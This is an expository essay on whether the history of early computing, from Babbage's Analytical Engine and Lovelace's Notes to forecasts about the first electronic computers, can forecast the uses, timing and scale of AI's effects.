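# Comparing AI with the Early Computer: What the History of Computing Can and Cannot Forecast

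## How the comparison with early computing works as an argument

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the early history of the computer. Some start with the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who in the 1830s designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never built. He could hardly have imagined a smartphone, and perhaps people today are similarly unable to tell what AI will mostly be used for, even though they know the technology and some of its first uses. Others start with the first electronic computers, electricity or steam power, and draw conclusions about how fast AI will spread or how much it will change the economy.

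*Invention*, a short, undated web essay, makes the comparison in its plainest form and concludes that "we can predict iteration but not invention." It begins with Babbage's prediction that the labour of calculation would one day hold back science unless a machine took it over. According to the essay, that day had already come, but nobody noticed because the supply of computing power had never changed. Babbage could grasp that machines would someday produce logarithmic tables faster. The essay contrasts this with the live map on a phone, which people adopted so completely that they scarcely remember how they managed before. The author predicts that much more powerful computers will make such maps look as crude as gears computing logarithms, and that nobody can yet describe what will replace them.

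The essay is about future computing power and never mentions AI, so anyone who applies it to AI adds their own step to the argument. The Babbage prediction it quotes is also odd evidence for the claim that people cannot foresee what a computer is for, because it was a correct forecast about a calculator. In *Automatic Computation*, the historian of computing Doron Swade traces the prediction to a letter Babbage wrote to David Brewster in November 1822. Babbage was then working on the Difference Engine, a special-purpose calculator for mathematical tables. His general-purpose design came only after 1834, though his hopes for his machines went beyond tables from the start.

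Forecasters still turn to history, mainly because they have little else. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study of how people and language models use analogies, describes analogy as a basis for decisions where data are sparse, and warns that a poorly chosen one leads to serious errors. Data are sparse for long-range forecasts of AI because they concern systems that do not yet exist. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that detailed knowledge of present AI cannot settle what later systems will be like. They argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology develops over long periods, a question of history as much as engineering.

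Historical comparisons also have more modest uses than forecasting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars cite Niels Bohr's proposal to put atomic energy under international control when they want people to consider equally bold proposals about AI. A precedent can widen the range of options in this way even if it resembles AI much less closely than a forecast would require.

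### Three conclusions and the evidence each one needs

People draw three conclusions from the comparison with computing, and often run them together: that nobody can foresee the uses of AI, that its effects will take decades to arrive, and that those effects will be of a certain size. *Invention*, for example, ends with the line "You have no idea how amazing the future is really going to be," which moves from not knowing the uses to expecting large effects. But an unforeseen use may be trivial, and a technology can have large effects without a wide range of surprising uses. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare and international relations although few scholars would call them broadly useful across the economy.

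Testing the claim about uses requires comparing what people wrote before the uses appeared with what happened, and counting the correct predictions as well as the wrong ones. It also requires checking whether people were trying to predict those uses. Someone who never wrote about portable maps did not make a false forecast about them, and that silence is weaker evidence than a confident mistake.

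The claim about timing needs dates and a cause of delay that would apply again. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts electricity, computing, the internet and AI on one timeline, from a breakthrough to a first usable product to a mass standard. Electricity took fourteen years from breakthrough to product. Computing took six, from the microprocessor in 1971 to the Apple II and its rivals in 1977. AI also took six, from the neural network AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The mass standards for computing and AI, the IBM PC and ChatGPT, each followed about four years later.

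These intervals depend heavily on the starting date chosen. If computing starts with Babbage's work of 1834 instead of the microprocessor, the wait for a usable product grows from six years to 143. The dates also mostly track deployment, which means making a technology available to users. Claims that AI will need decades are usually about diffusion, which means the spread of productive use, including the changes in habits and organisations it requires. A technology can reach the public in a few years and raise measured productivity much later, so the short intervals do not refute a forecast of slow diffusion. The same paper reports that firms adopt AI later than their workers do, as they did with electricity and the PC.

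The claim about size needs measurements and a standard to compare them with. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the eras of electricity and information technology were similar, and expected higher growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon held that information technology did not measure up to electricity. They disagreed even though the technology was already in use and economic statistics were available. For AI, the estimate depends heavily on which comparison is chosen. Nielsen's *How Big Is AI?* uses the internet to explain early adoption, the broad sweep of human history for the next thirty years, and biology for speculation beyond that.

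The largest effect commonly discussed is that of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial or agricultural revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, introduced this sense in 2016. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Business writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore propose three separate levels: irreversible change in one important domain, broad change like that brought by electricity, and change in the whole course of civilisation.

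On their account, the computer does not reach the top of this scale. They place it, with the internet, in the latest of five technological transformations since 1770, and they find that none of the five alone changed long-run measures such as world output as broadly as the industrial revolution did. So anyone who expects AI to be about as important as the computer is forecasting that AI will not be transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense. The computer is too small a precedent to support a forecast of a new industrial revolution.

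### Carrying a conclusion from the computer to AI

An argument by analogy reasons from a known case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Here the source is the computer and the target is AI. Because the two are alike in some respects, the arguer infers that the target probably or plausibly shares a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants.

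The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. The terms that go with her table come from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy holds the features of the source whose counterpart in the target is still unknown, and the conclusion comes from there. Applied to Babbage, the table looks like this:

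| | Computer in Babbage's time (source case) | AI now (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | One machine can serve many purposes | One system can serve many purposes |
| | Early uses speed up existing work | Many early uses speed up existing work |
| Negative analogy | The general-purpose machine stays on paper, without users | Products have reached a mass public |
| Neutral analogy | The main later uses lay beyond what the designer described | The main later uses may lie beyond what developers describe |

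The number of similarities does not determine whether an argument from analogy is good. The encyclopedia cites a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", for line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Hesse required that the similarities be observable, that the shared features be causally related in the source to the feature being carried over, and that there be no known difference in anything essential to the source. By that last requirement, physicists' analogy between heat and the flow of a fluid became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

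Hesse never defined "essential", and the encyclopedia entry objects that what is essential depends on the conclusion. For example, rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, but a mathematician who knows that the square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter can still sensibly conjecture that the cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area. Paul Bartha's 2010 test accounts for this with two conditions. The arguer must state a clear link, within the source case, between the shared features and the conclusion, and there must be no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and it is critical if it removes something the stated link depends on. The fact that early computers had gears and AI runs on silicon is therefore irrelevant unless the stated link depends on gears.

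*Invention* offers a psychological explanation of the link between a computer's generality and its unforeseen uses, which is that people notice a limit only after something lifts it. The idea of an affordance gives a firmer explanation. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". What an object affords depends on the user. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child. One object also has many affordances, so a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob. Gibson thought that the environment may hold many affordances that no animal has yet used. The designer Don Norman, in *Affordances and Design*, agrees that affordances are relationships that people need not see or know about, and he suspects that nobody knows them all even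 for everyday objects. A technology's affordances are therefore the uses it makes possible for particular users in particular surroundings, whether or not its maker intended them.

Babbage may have overlooked things that his Engine, once built, would have let a Victorian user do. He did not overlook the live map in the same sense, because the Engine could not have provided one in 1834. A phone can show a live map only with the help of satellites, a radio network and digital map data. These are complementary inventions, meaning further inventions or reorganisations that a technology needs before its main uses appear. Fibre optics played this role for the laser in telephony. Someone predicting the live map from the Engine would have had to predict the satellites, the radio network and the map data as well.

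That gives the argument the link Bartha asks for. The more purposes a machine can serve, the more its eventual uses depend on other people's inventions, about which its designer has no special knowledge. This link is plausible, but it mainly supports doubt about forecasts of uses that require complementary inventions. It gives much less reason to doubt forecasts of uses that need hardly any, such as having a machine draft a letter.

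Bartha's other condition is harder to judge, since at least three differences might be critical. First, AI has users, and a forecaster can watch them find new affordances, whereas Babbage had no users to watch. Second, AI might also be a method of invention, a technology that raises the rate at which people produce other technologies, which could bring the complementary inventions sooner. Third, AI researchers have long described their goal in terms of the work AI would take over. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Herbert Simon, who in 1965 anticipated machines able to substitute for any human function in an organisation. If that comes about, a list of existing jobs is already a long list of AI's uses, though it leaves out the new ones. These are all factual matters that have to be settled with evidence about AI rather than by its resemblance to Babbage's case.

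Even an analogy that meets both conditions may provide only modest support. Philosophers distinguish arguments that make a hypothesis worth taking seriously from arguments that give it a probability, and many good analogies do only the first. Daniela Bailer-Jones, whom the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites, similarly distinguishes models, which are tools for prediction and explanation, from analogical arguments, which aim at plausibility. The Babbage argument makes it reasonable to suspect that lists of AI's future uses are incomplete, but it gives no basis for estimating how incomplete they are or when the missing uses will appear.

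### General-purpose technologies and reference classes

Economists who want dates and magnitudes usually compare AI with a category, general-purpose technologies, rather than with the computer alone. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts inventions in the sectors using it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three properties in a 1995 paper. They argue that a feedback loop distinguishes such technologies from others. The technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and the resulting inventions encourage its producers to improve it further. Their example is the electric motor, whose benefits to manufacturing went well beyond cheaper energy.

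*AI and the Economy* (2026) states that AI satisfies all three conditions, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* agrees. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that AI qualifies for the sake of their analysis, but leave open whether it is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, a part of data science, or none of these. If AI is an extension of information technology, then the computer's history is AI's own earlier history rather than a separate case to compare it with.

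The label "general purpose technology" can also make an argument circular. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a common definition from Richard Lipsey and colleagues, under which such a technology "eventually" comes into wide use and has many spillovers. Anyone who applies that definition to a young technology is already predicting wide use, so they cannot use the label as a reason to expect it.

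Agrawal and colleagues also point out that research on these technologies has concentrated on what they share, chiefly the cost of complementary invention, although each brings a different benefit. Steam supplied power, the internet made communication cheap, and recent AI lowers the cost of prediction in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. They reinterpret a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Advanced internet systems, which require expertise, spread more in large cities. Email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places, where cheap communication with the outside was worth more. The shared cost explains the first pattern, but the second makes sense only if we consider the internet's particular benefit. A forecaster who applies the computer's pattern of adoption to AI therefore needs some reason to think that the same kinds of firms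 will benefit.

A forecaster who wants a probability chooses a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new one. General-purpose technologies are an obvious candidate, but the class is small, and economists disagree about its members. Kohler (2024), in *Analysis of Key AI Analogies*, compares AI with seven precedents and parallels, including electricity and nuclear fission, and argues that none matches AI across the fifty or more characteristics that matter for governing it. Kohler warns that relying on one of them leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

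Adding cases helps only if the forecaster avoids hindsight selection, the bias that comes from choosing cases because of how they turned out. Babbage is an easy example to choose because computers became so important. Essays about the future seldom mention inventions that did what their makers expected and little else. To estimate how often an invention's uses exceed its maker's expectations, a forecaster would have to select inventions by a rule fixed in advance and include the unremarkable ones.

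## What Babbage and Lovelace foresaw and what they missed

Babbage and the people around him left enough writing to show how much of the computer's future they saw. Babbage explained the Analytical Engine to a group of scientists in Turin in 1840. One of them, the military engineer Luigi Menabrea, published a description in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace, a countess who had studied mathematics, published an English translation a year later as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. She added seven notes, lettered A to G and titled *Notes by the Translator*, which are about three times as long as the memoir and contain the boldest ideas of the period. Babbage gave his own account in 1864, in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*.

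### From tables to a general-purpose machine

Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to make mathematical tables. Astronomers and navigators used printed tables of logarithms and sines, which people calculated by hand. The machine reduced this work to addition. Menabrea explains the method with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Starting with the square 9, the gap before it, 5, and the constant increase, 2, you can find every later square by adding. The next gap is 5 + 2 = 7, so the next square is 9 + 7 = 16. The gap after that is 7 + 2 = 9, which gives 16 + 9 = 25. The same method works for any polynomial. If its highest power is *m*, the differences become constant after *m* steps, and a machine with *m* + 1 registers can tabulate it. Logarithms do not follow a polynomial, but one fits them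 closely over a short stretch, after which the operator has to supply new starting values.

In July 1822 Babbage told Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, that by his estimate his machine would cut the staff needed to produce large mathematical tables from ninety-six to twelve. He based the estimate on how the French government had produced its great tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the starting values, and sixty to eighty people who knew little beyond elementary arithmetic did the additions. A small working model of the machine had already produced forty-four figures a minute, about as fast as a person could copy them down.

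The Analytical Engine, which Babbage began to design in 1834, had a "store" that held numbers on columns of wheels and a separate "mill" that did the arithmetic. Punched cards controlled both. Babbage took the idea from the Jacquard loom, in which the pattern of holes in the cards determines which threads rise. Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Variable cards directed numbers from particular columns of the store to the mill and sent the result back to another column. Number cards supplied constants, such as logarithms.

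The cards hung in a chain over a turning prism, and the mechanism could turn the prism backwards to use the same cards again, which allowed the machine to run loops. Lovelace calculated that three operation cards could replace 330 when eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations.

Branching was harder to explain. In Turin, Professor Ottaviano Mossotti told Babbage that he could accept a machine that did algebra, but could not see how it would judge which step to take next when that depended on earlier results. Babbage answered with the example of solving an equation by trial. The machine substitutes one value after another until the result changes sign. If it subtracts 511 from 423, the result is negative, so the wheels run back past zero and the carry runs off the top of the column. There it moves a lever, which can make the machine move on to the next set of cards.

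These features made the design general-purpose. The Difference Engine could only repeat additions in a fixed pattern, whereas the Analytical Engine could perform any sequence of the four operations, repeat any part of it, and choose its next step based on its own results. A new problem required only new cards. The store was finite, but the machine could punch numbers on cards and read them back later, so Babbage could say that he had replaced the need for unlimited space with a need for unlimited time. In the terms Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s, such a machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and cards.

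### The planned Engine beside a phone

In 1835 Babbage intended the Engine to hold a hundred numbers of twenty-five digits, and by 1864 a thousand numbers of fifty digits. The Engine never ran, so its speeds were only estimates. Menabrea reported that it would multiply two twenty-digit numbers in three minutes at most. Babbage later estimated that it would take one minute to multiply two fifty-digit numbers and one second to do an addition.

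A decimal digit carries about 3.32 bits, so the store of 1864 would have held 50,000 × 3.32 ≈ 166,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. By comparison, a phone might have 8 gigabytes of working memory and a processor core that runs at 3 billion cycles a second. The core handles 64 bits at a time, so a fifty-digit number (166 bits) takes up three of its words, and multiplying two such numbers takes nine small multiplications and some additions. A reasonable allowance for this is thirty cycles, or ten billionths of a second.

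| | Analytical Engine, 1864 plan | Phone, one core | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | about 21 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes | about 385,000 |
| Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers | 60 seconds | about 10 nanoseconds | about 6 billion |

At these rates, the Engine would have needed about 190 years to do the multiplications that one core does in a second. Even if it had worked exactly as planned, it would have been too slow to process photographs or recorded sound. A phone photograph has about 12 million pixels, and crudely brightening it by adding one number to each pixel would have taken the Engine 139 days. One second of sound at compact-disc quality consists of 44,100 numbers, and a single addition to each would have taken more than twelve hours. The Engine could, however, have handled a tune written as a few hundred notes.

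### Predictions about science

In his 1822 prediction, described in the previous section, Babbage expected trouble "unless this or some equivalent method" relieved science of its arithmetic. By "this" he meant the Difference Engine, which was not a general-purpose computer. The prediction is therefore no evidence of what the inventor of a general-purpose computer could foresee.

In 1822 Babbage was interested in more than tables. He wrote five papers on the Difference Engine in the second half of that year, and in four of them he explored what it could do for mathematics. He pointed out, for example, that it could solve equations for which nobody had a method. The operator would turn the handle until the column of results showed zero, and the number of turns would be the answer. Swade traces the impression that Babbage cared only about tables to Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who championed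 the machine in 1834. Lardner's hosts had objected that the topic was too hard for their audiences, so he played down the mathematics and emphasized the errors in printed tables. The leading experts in England, Sweden and France rejected the machine as a way of making tables, even though its promoters advertised that use most.

In an 1837 manuscript, which Swade quotes, Babbage predicted that once engines existed "in the capitals and universities of the world", scientists would rewrite their formulas to suit the machine. In his example, one version of a formula needed thirty-five multiplications and six additions, while an equivalent version needed five multiplications and one addition. In 1864 he again predicted that an Analytical Engine would "necessarily guide the future course of the science", because people would always ask which method gave the result in the shortest time. This was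 an excellent forecast, since the study of efficient algorithms did not yet exist as a subject and is now a large part of computer science.

He even suspected that the machine might eliminate the need for the tables he had set out to manufacture. People used tables to avoid repeating calculations. Babbage thought the Engine would probably calculate a logarithm faster than an attendant could fetch the right card, but he added that only time would tell.

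Babbage was less accurate about how much computing people would want. He thought science would not need more than fifty digits for a long time, and he was right, since most scientific software today uses about sixteen. But a common form of encryption multiplies 617-digit numbers. By Babbage's own rule that multiplication time grows with the square of the numbers' length, the Engine would have needed nearly three hours for one such multiplication. He also planned room for a thousand numbers, which he thought "more than sufficient", although he noted that a store a hundred times larger would be possible.

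Menabrea and Lovelace both expected the Engine to have uses that they could not yet name. Menabrea listed its advantages as accuracy, speed and the saving of intellectual labour, then asked "who can foresee the consequences of such an invention?" Lovelace divided the practical results into some that she could already hint at and others "which it may not yet be possible to foresee". She thought that the growing needs of science, and practical experience with a working machine, would reveal the others. People who now cite Babbage to show that inventors cannot foresee the consequences of their work are repeating a point that his own circle made. But Menabrea and Lovelace expected the surprises to come from science, and neither suggested that most owners of such machines would use them to talk to friends.

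### Symbols, music and originality

Lovelace's most famous idea comes from her definition of an operation as any process that changes the relation between two or more things, which makes arithmetic only one kind of operation. She concluded in Note A that the Engine "might act upon other things besides number" if their relations followed rules that the mechanism could apply. If the relations between musical notes followed such rules, the machine could compose pieces "of any degree of complexity or extent". She described composition, which needs relatively few operations, and did not mention recording or playing sound.

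In Note E, Lovelace thought the machine could give its results in algebraic letters as well as numbers, but reported that nobody considered the extra mechanism worth its cost. Computer algebra, the use she foresaw, is now routine.

Note G sets out how the Engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that occurs in formulas for sums of powers. Lovelace deliberately chose a roundabout method to show what the machine could do. It uses the equation

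0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

in which the Bs are the Bernoulli numbers, in her numbering, and each A depends only on *n*. For *n* = 1 this gives 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ = 1/6. For *n* = 2 it gives 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ = −1/30. Each answer goes into the next round. Lovelace listed the operations one by one, with a test at operation 7 that sends the machine down one of two paths, and a group of eleven operations that it repeats for each further number. Twenty-five operation cards are enough, however many numbers the user wants.

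Operation 4 in the printed table has a division the wrong way round, so a machine that followed the table exactly would have given wrong answers. Lovelace foresaw software bugs, conceding in Note A that "the cards may give it wrong orders", but she underestimated them, because she thought such errors much less likely than slips in calculation by hand.

In Note G, Lovelace also warned against exaggerated hopes for the Engine. She wrote that it could not originate anything or anticipate mathematical truths, and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The Bernoulli program fits this description, since Lovelace knew every step. Turing discussed whether the description holds for all computers in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

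Turing's main reply to Lovelace was that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could originate things, the Engine could do so too by imitating it, given enough storage and speed. He thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage. He answered the weaker claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of the rules they lay down. He expected critics to object that such surprise comes from the observer's ignorance and shows nothing creative in the machine, and replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. He also proposed building machines that learn, whose teachers would often not know what was going on inside them.

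Turing's argument from universality shows only that, if some digital machine can originate things, the Engine could too. Later programs did originate things. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. McCune had told the program how to search, but he did not know the proof. Lovelace's sentence is false if it means that machines cannot find mathematical truths unknown to their makers. It remains true if "whatever we know how to order it to perform" includes ordering a machine to search or to learn, but then it excludes very little.

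Lovelace was also too quick to dismiss an idea in Note F, where she thought that inventing arbitrary rules for number series and having the Engine run them would be hardly more than "philosophical amusement". Sequences from invented rules are now used in simulations and encryption. Babbage had taken the idea more seriously twenty years earlier. Swade describes how Babbage imagined gearing the Difference Engine's columns together in unusual ways, obtained new series with no known formula, and then looked for the formulas.

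### Games of skill

Babbage also argued that a machine could play any game of skill. Most people he asked believed that such games required human reason. He replied that a machine needs only a rule for the best move in each position, and he sketched one. The machine should win immediately if it can, otherwise block an opponent who is about to win, otherwise look for a move that creates two threats at once, and otherwise look further ahead. He worked out a mechanism for noughts and crosses, and considered exhibiting it to raise money for the Analytical Engine. By his own account, he took up the problem well after 1843, as a test of his methods. Samuel Pizelo argues in the journal *Game Studies* that games mattered much earlier, and that studying them gave Babbage tools for designing the Engine.

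Babbage correctly predicted that machines would play chess, but he misjudged what would make it difficult. He calculated that the Engine could represent far more combinations than the longest game would need. That was true, but working through the combinations is much harder than representing them, and no computer has ever searched chess to the end. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, looked a limited number of moves ahead and estimated the value of the positions it reached.

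Babbage also had to decide what the machine should do when two moves were equally good. He planned for it to count the games it had won and choose one move if the number was even and the other if it was odd. *The Metaphysics of an Automaton*, published in The Spectator in July 1864, argued that this case showed the boundary between machine and mind. A machine could follow necessary rules better than a person, but free choice began where the rules did not determine the move. Like Lovelace's argument about originality, this one placed the machine's limit at whatever the designer had to decide in advance.

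### Sorting the predictions

| Prediction | Author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic will hold back science unless machines take it over | Babbage, 1822 | Hit |
| Scientists will choose methods that save machine time | Babbage, 1837; Babbage, 1864 | Hit |
| The machine can work on symbols and compose music | Lovelace, 1843 | Hit |
| Engines will stand in capitals and universities | Babbage, 1837 | Partial: true at first, but people now own them |
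| Wrong instructions will cause errors, though seldom | Lovelace, 1843 | Partial: far more common than she expected |
| Fifty digits will suffice for a long time | Babbage, 1864 | Partial: true in science, false in encryption |
| A machine can play any game of skill | Babbage, 1864 | Partial: right in principle, wrong about chess |
| Room for a thousand numbers is more than enough | Babbage, 1864 | Miss |
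| Series from invented rules have little practical use | Lovelace, 1843 | Miss |
| The machine cannot originate anything | Lovelace, 1843 | True of her program, a miss for computers in general |

None of the three texts mentions using the machine to communicate or to handle pictures, or suggests that individuals would own one. These omissions count for less than the mistakes in the table, and the record is incomplete. According to the preface of *Babbage's Calculating Engines*, a collection his son Henry published in 1889, Babbage never wrote a full description of any of his machines.

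Many of their correct predictions follow from the generality of the design. A machine that can apply any set of exact rules can in principle compose music or play chess, if harmony and chess have exact rules. Lovelace and Babbage could work this out on paper. They mostly missed uses that had to wait for electronics, networks and low prices. At one addition a second, the machine would have been too slow for editing photographs. Personal ownership was even more remote, because the machine needed an attendant to fetch cards when a bell rang.

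That explanation is incomplete, because Babbage and Lovelace already knew of some of the technologies behind the uses they left out. Lovelace mentions a woven portrait of Jacquard made with 24,000 punched cards, which was in effect a picture stored as holes. The Engine was to punch cards of its own, and Swade includes a graph plotter among its planned outputs. Babbage had also invented a system of signalling numbers with flashes of light. He demonstrated it from a window of his house in 1851, and he discussed sending the time to the coast by electricity. He doesn't connect the two inventions in his chapter on the Engine, and he had little reason to while a single machine would have cost a fortune and worked at the speed of a clerk. Low prices made existing uses cheaper and also made it worth considering combinations that would have been absurd before.

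Lovelace's mistakes about originality and invented series do not fit the explanation either. Both concern what a general-purpose machine could do in principle, and Turing's answer required no knowledge of transistors. So some of the failures came from not fully working out what generality implied.

Knowing that a machine is general-purpose also gives a forecaster very little idea of which uses will matter. Lovelace wrote one sentence about music, introduced with "supposing, for instance", and many pages about algebra. She could not have known that entertainment would become a much larger use of computers than calculating the moon's orbit, one of her main practical examples. A long list of things AI could do in principle has the same weakness, since it does not rank them by importance.

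### Whose foresight it was

Historians disagree about how much of the Notes is Lovelace's own. Babbage wrote in 1864 that he had suggested several of the illustrations, but that she alone chose which to use and did all the algebra except that for the Bernoulli numbers. He had done that part to save her trouble, and she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake". An editor's note to a modern reprint of Menabrea's memoir describes the Notes as written "in close collaboration with Babbage". Babbage had also prepared about two dozen simpler programs between 1837 and 1840, which he never published. These count against calling Lovelace the first programmer, although hers was the first substantial program in print.

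Who had the wider idea matters more for forecasting. Lovelace says in Note A that she does not know whether Babbage ever regarded the Engine as the embodiment of a general science of operations, but that the idea had "forcibly occurred" to her. If we accept her account, an outside reader saw the non-numerical uses more clearly than the designer did. A forecaster who asks only a technology's builders what it is for may therefore miss some of the best answers. This lesson is tentative because it rests on one remark by one of two close collaborators.

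Modern readers can also find too much in Lovelace's *Notes*. An exhibition text credits them with the equivalents of branching, looping and parallel processing. Branching and looping are plainly there. Parallel processing is doubtful, because Lovelace states in Note B that the mill can act on only one pair of numbers at a time, though Menabrea mentions producing several results at once when making tables, and Swade finds provision for more than one mill in Babbage's designs. Swade also uses modern terms for such features, but puts them in quotation marks to remind readers that Babbage never used them. Lovelace's passage on music is a conditional statement about rules of harmony, and it would be a stretch to read it as a forecast of today's music generators, which learn from recordings.

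### The weakness of the case as a precedent

Nobody built the Analytical Engine, so its history can show what intelligent people inferred from a design, but not how long a computer takes to spread or how people discover new uses for one.

The Engine also had little influence on the computers that followed. Bruce Collier, in *The Little Engines That Could've*, says that Babbage was not "influential upon what followed him". The designers of ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, did not know the details of Babbage's plans. Howard Aiken, who built the Harvard Mark I during the war, praised Babbage but did not know how the Engine worked, and his own machine lacked the Engine's ability to branch. The century between the Engine and the electronic computer is a poor measure of how long a technology takes to mature, because for most of that time hardly anyone was working on the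 problem.

Babbage's forecasts about his own project were poor. In 1835 he announced that he had overcome the greatest difficulties and would finish the plans in a few months, but he was still changing them decades later. Lovelace hoped in 1843 that her generation would know the machines from more than "pen, ink and paper". In 1888 Henry Babbage, in *The Analytical Engine*, was still sure that someone would complete the engine one day. By then the expected uses had spread a little beyond science, and he gave the example of valuing life insurance policies.

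A later reconstruction showed that Victorian metalwork was precise enough to make a machine like Babbage's, although people often blame the engineering of the time for his failure. In the late 1840s Babbage designed a simpler calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, which calls for 8,000 parts, weighs four to five tonnes and calculates to thirty-one digits. The Science Museum in London completed a working calculating section in 1991, using materials and precision available in his time, and Swade reports that the printing apparatus followed in 2002. Swade's account of the earlier Difference Engine No. 1 suggests other causes for the failure. That machine required 25,000 parts, and work on it had taken a decade and a great deal of money when it stopped in 1833 because Babbage fell out with his engineer over payment.

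The reconstruction is much weaker evidence about the Analytical Engine, which was a far more complicated machine. Menabrea noted that the drawings did not yet combine all the parts. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science advised against building the machine, because its members could not estimate the cost or be sure it would work. As late as 2016, researchers who hoped to build it still had no consistent understanding of the drawings. They were unsure whether the machine could have run the Bernoulli program, which has to take a number from a different column on each repetition, although Lovelace had written that this was easy to arrange.

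People remember Babbage and Lovelace because computers later succeeded, and the same hindsight affects which of their sentences people quote. Readers look in Lovelace's Notes for music and thinking machines and skip the pages on lunar astronomy. Percy Ludgate, who published his own design for an analytical machine in 1909, gets much less attention, and nobody has found his drawings.

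## What people expected of the first electronic computers

Unlike Babbage, the people who built and bought the first electronic computers had working machines, but most of them still expected the world to need very few. Their forecasts are a fairer test than Babbage's of how well people foresee a computer's uses, because these people could watch one running and talk to its users.

### A few machines for science

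The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate firing tables for artillery. After its public demonstration in 1946, newspapers imagined computers that would help break the sound barrier, predict the weather, explain genetics and design terrible new weapons, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. All of these are large scientific calculations. *Business Week* wrote in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone.

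In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree thought of a computer as something like an observatory, which a country needs, but not in large numbers. In 1950 he counted one computer in Cambridge, one in Manchester and one at the National Physical Laboratory. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* quotes him as adding, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." Historian Simon Lavington's *Early British Computers* calls the ACE, the machine the laboratory planned, the "British national computer".

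Yet Hartree expected these few machines to matter enormously. According to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Douglas Hartree*, he told an interviewer that their implications were too vast for anyone to conceive. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, he mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could study because they needed too much calculation. Although he badly underestimated how many computers people would want, he was much closer to the truth about their importance.

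People often credit Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, with a similar estimate for the United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirmed from documents that Aiken once thought one or two computers would be enough. But Aiken meant only one special kind of use, a qualification that later writers left out.

### The "five computers" line and what Watson thought

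The best-known forecast of the period is probably an invention. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports finding no record of the line before 1981, when it appeared in a book of mistaken predictions. The IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal", and Watson's biographer Kevin Maney also doubts it. Maney checked about half a dozen famous quotations from technology leaders and found only one to be genuine, as Bott reported in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005).

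IBM believes the remark attributed to Thomas Watson, that there was a world market for about five computers, comes from a misunderstanding of what his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders on 28 April 1953. He was talking about a single model, the IBM 701. The company had shown a paper plan for it to some twenty possible customers. It expected five orders and got eighteen, although the machine rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. If IBM is right, people later mistook the five orders expected for this model for a forecast of the whole market. This is only the company's guess, though the number five appears in both statements.

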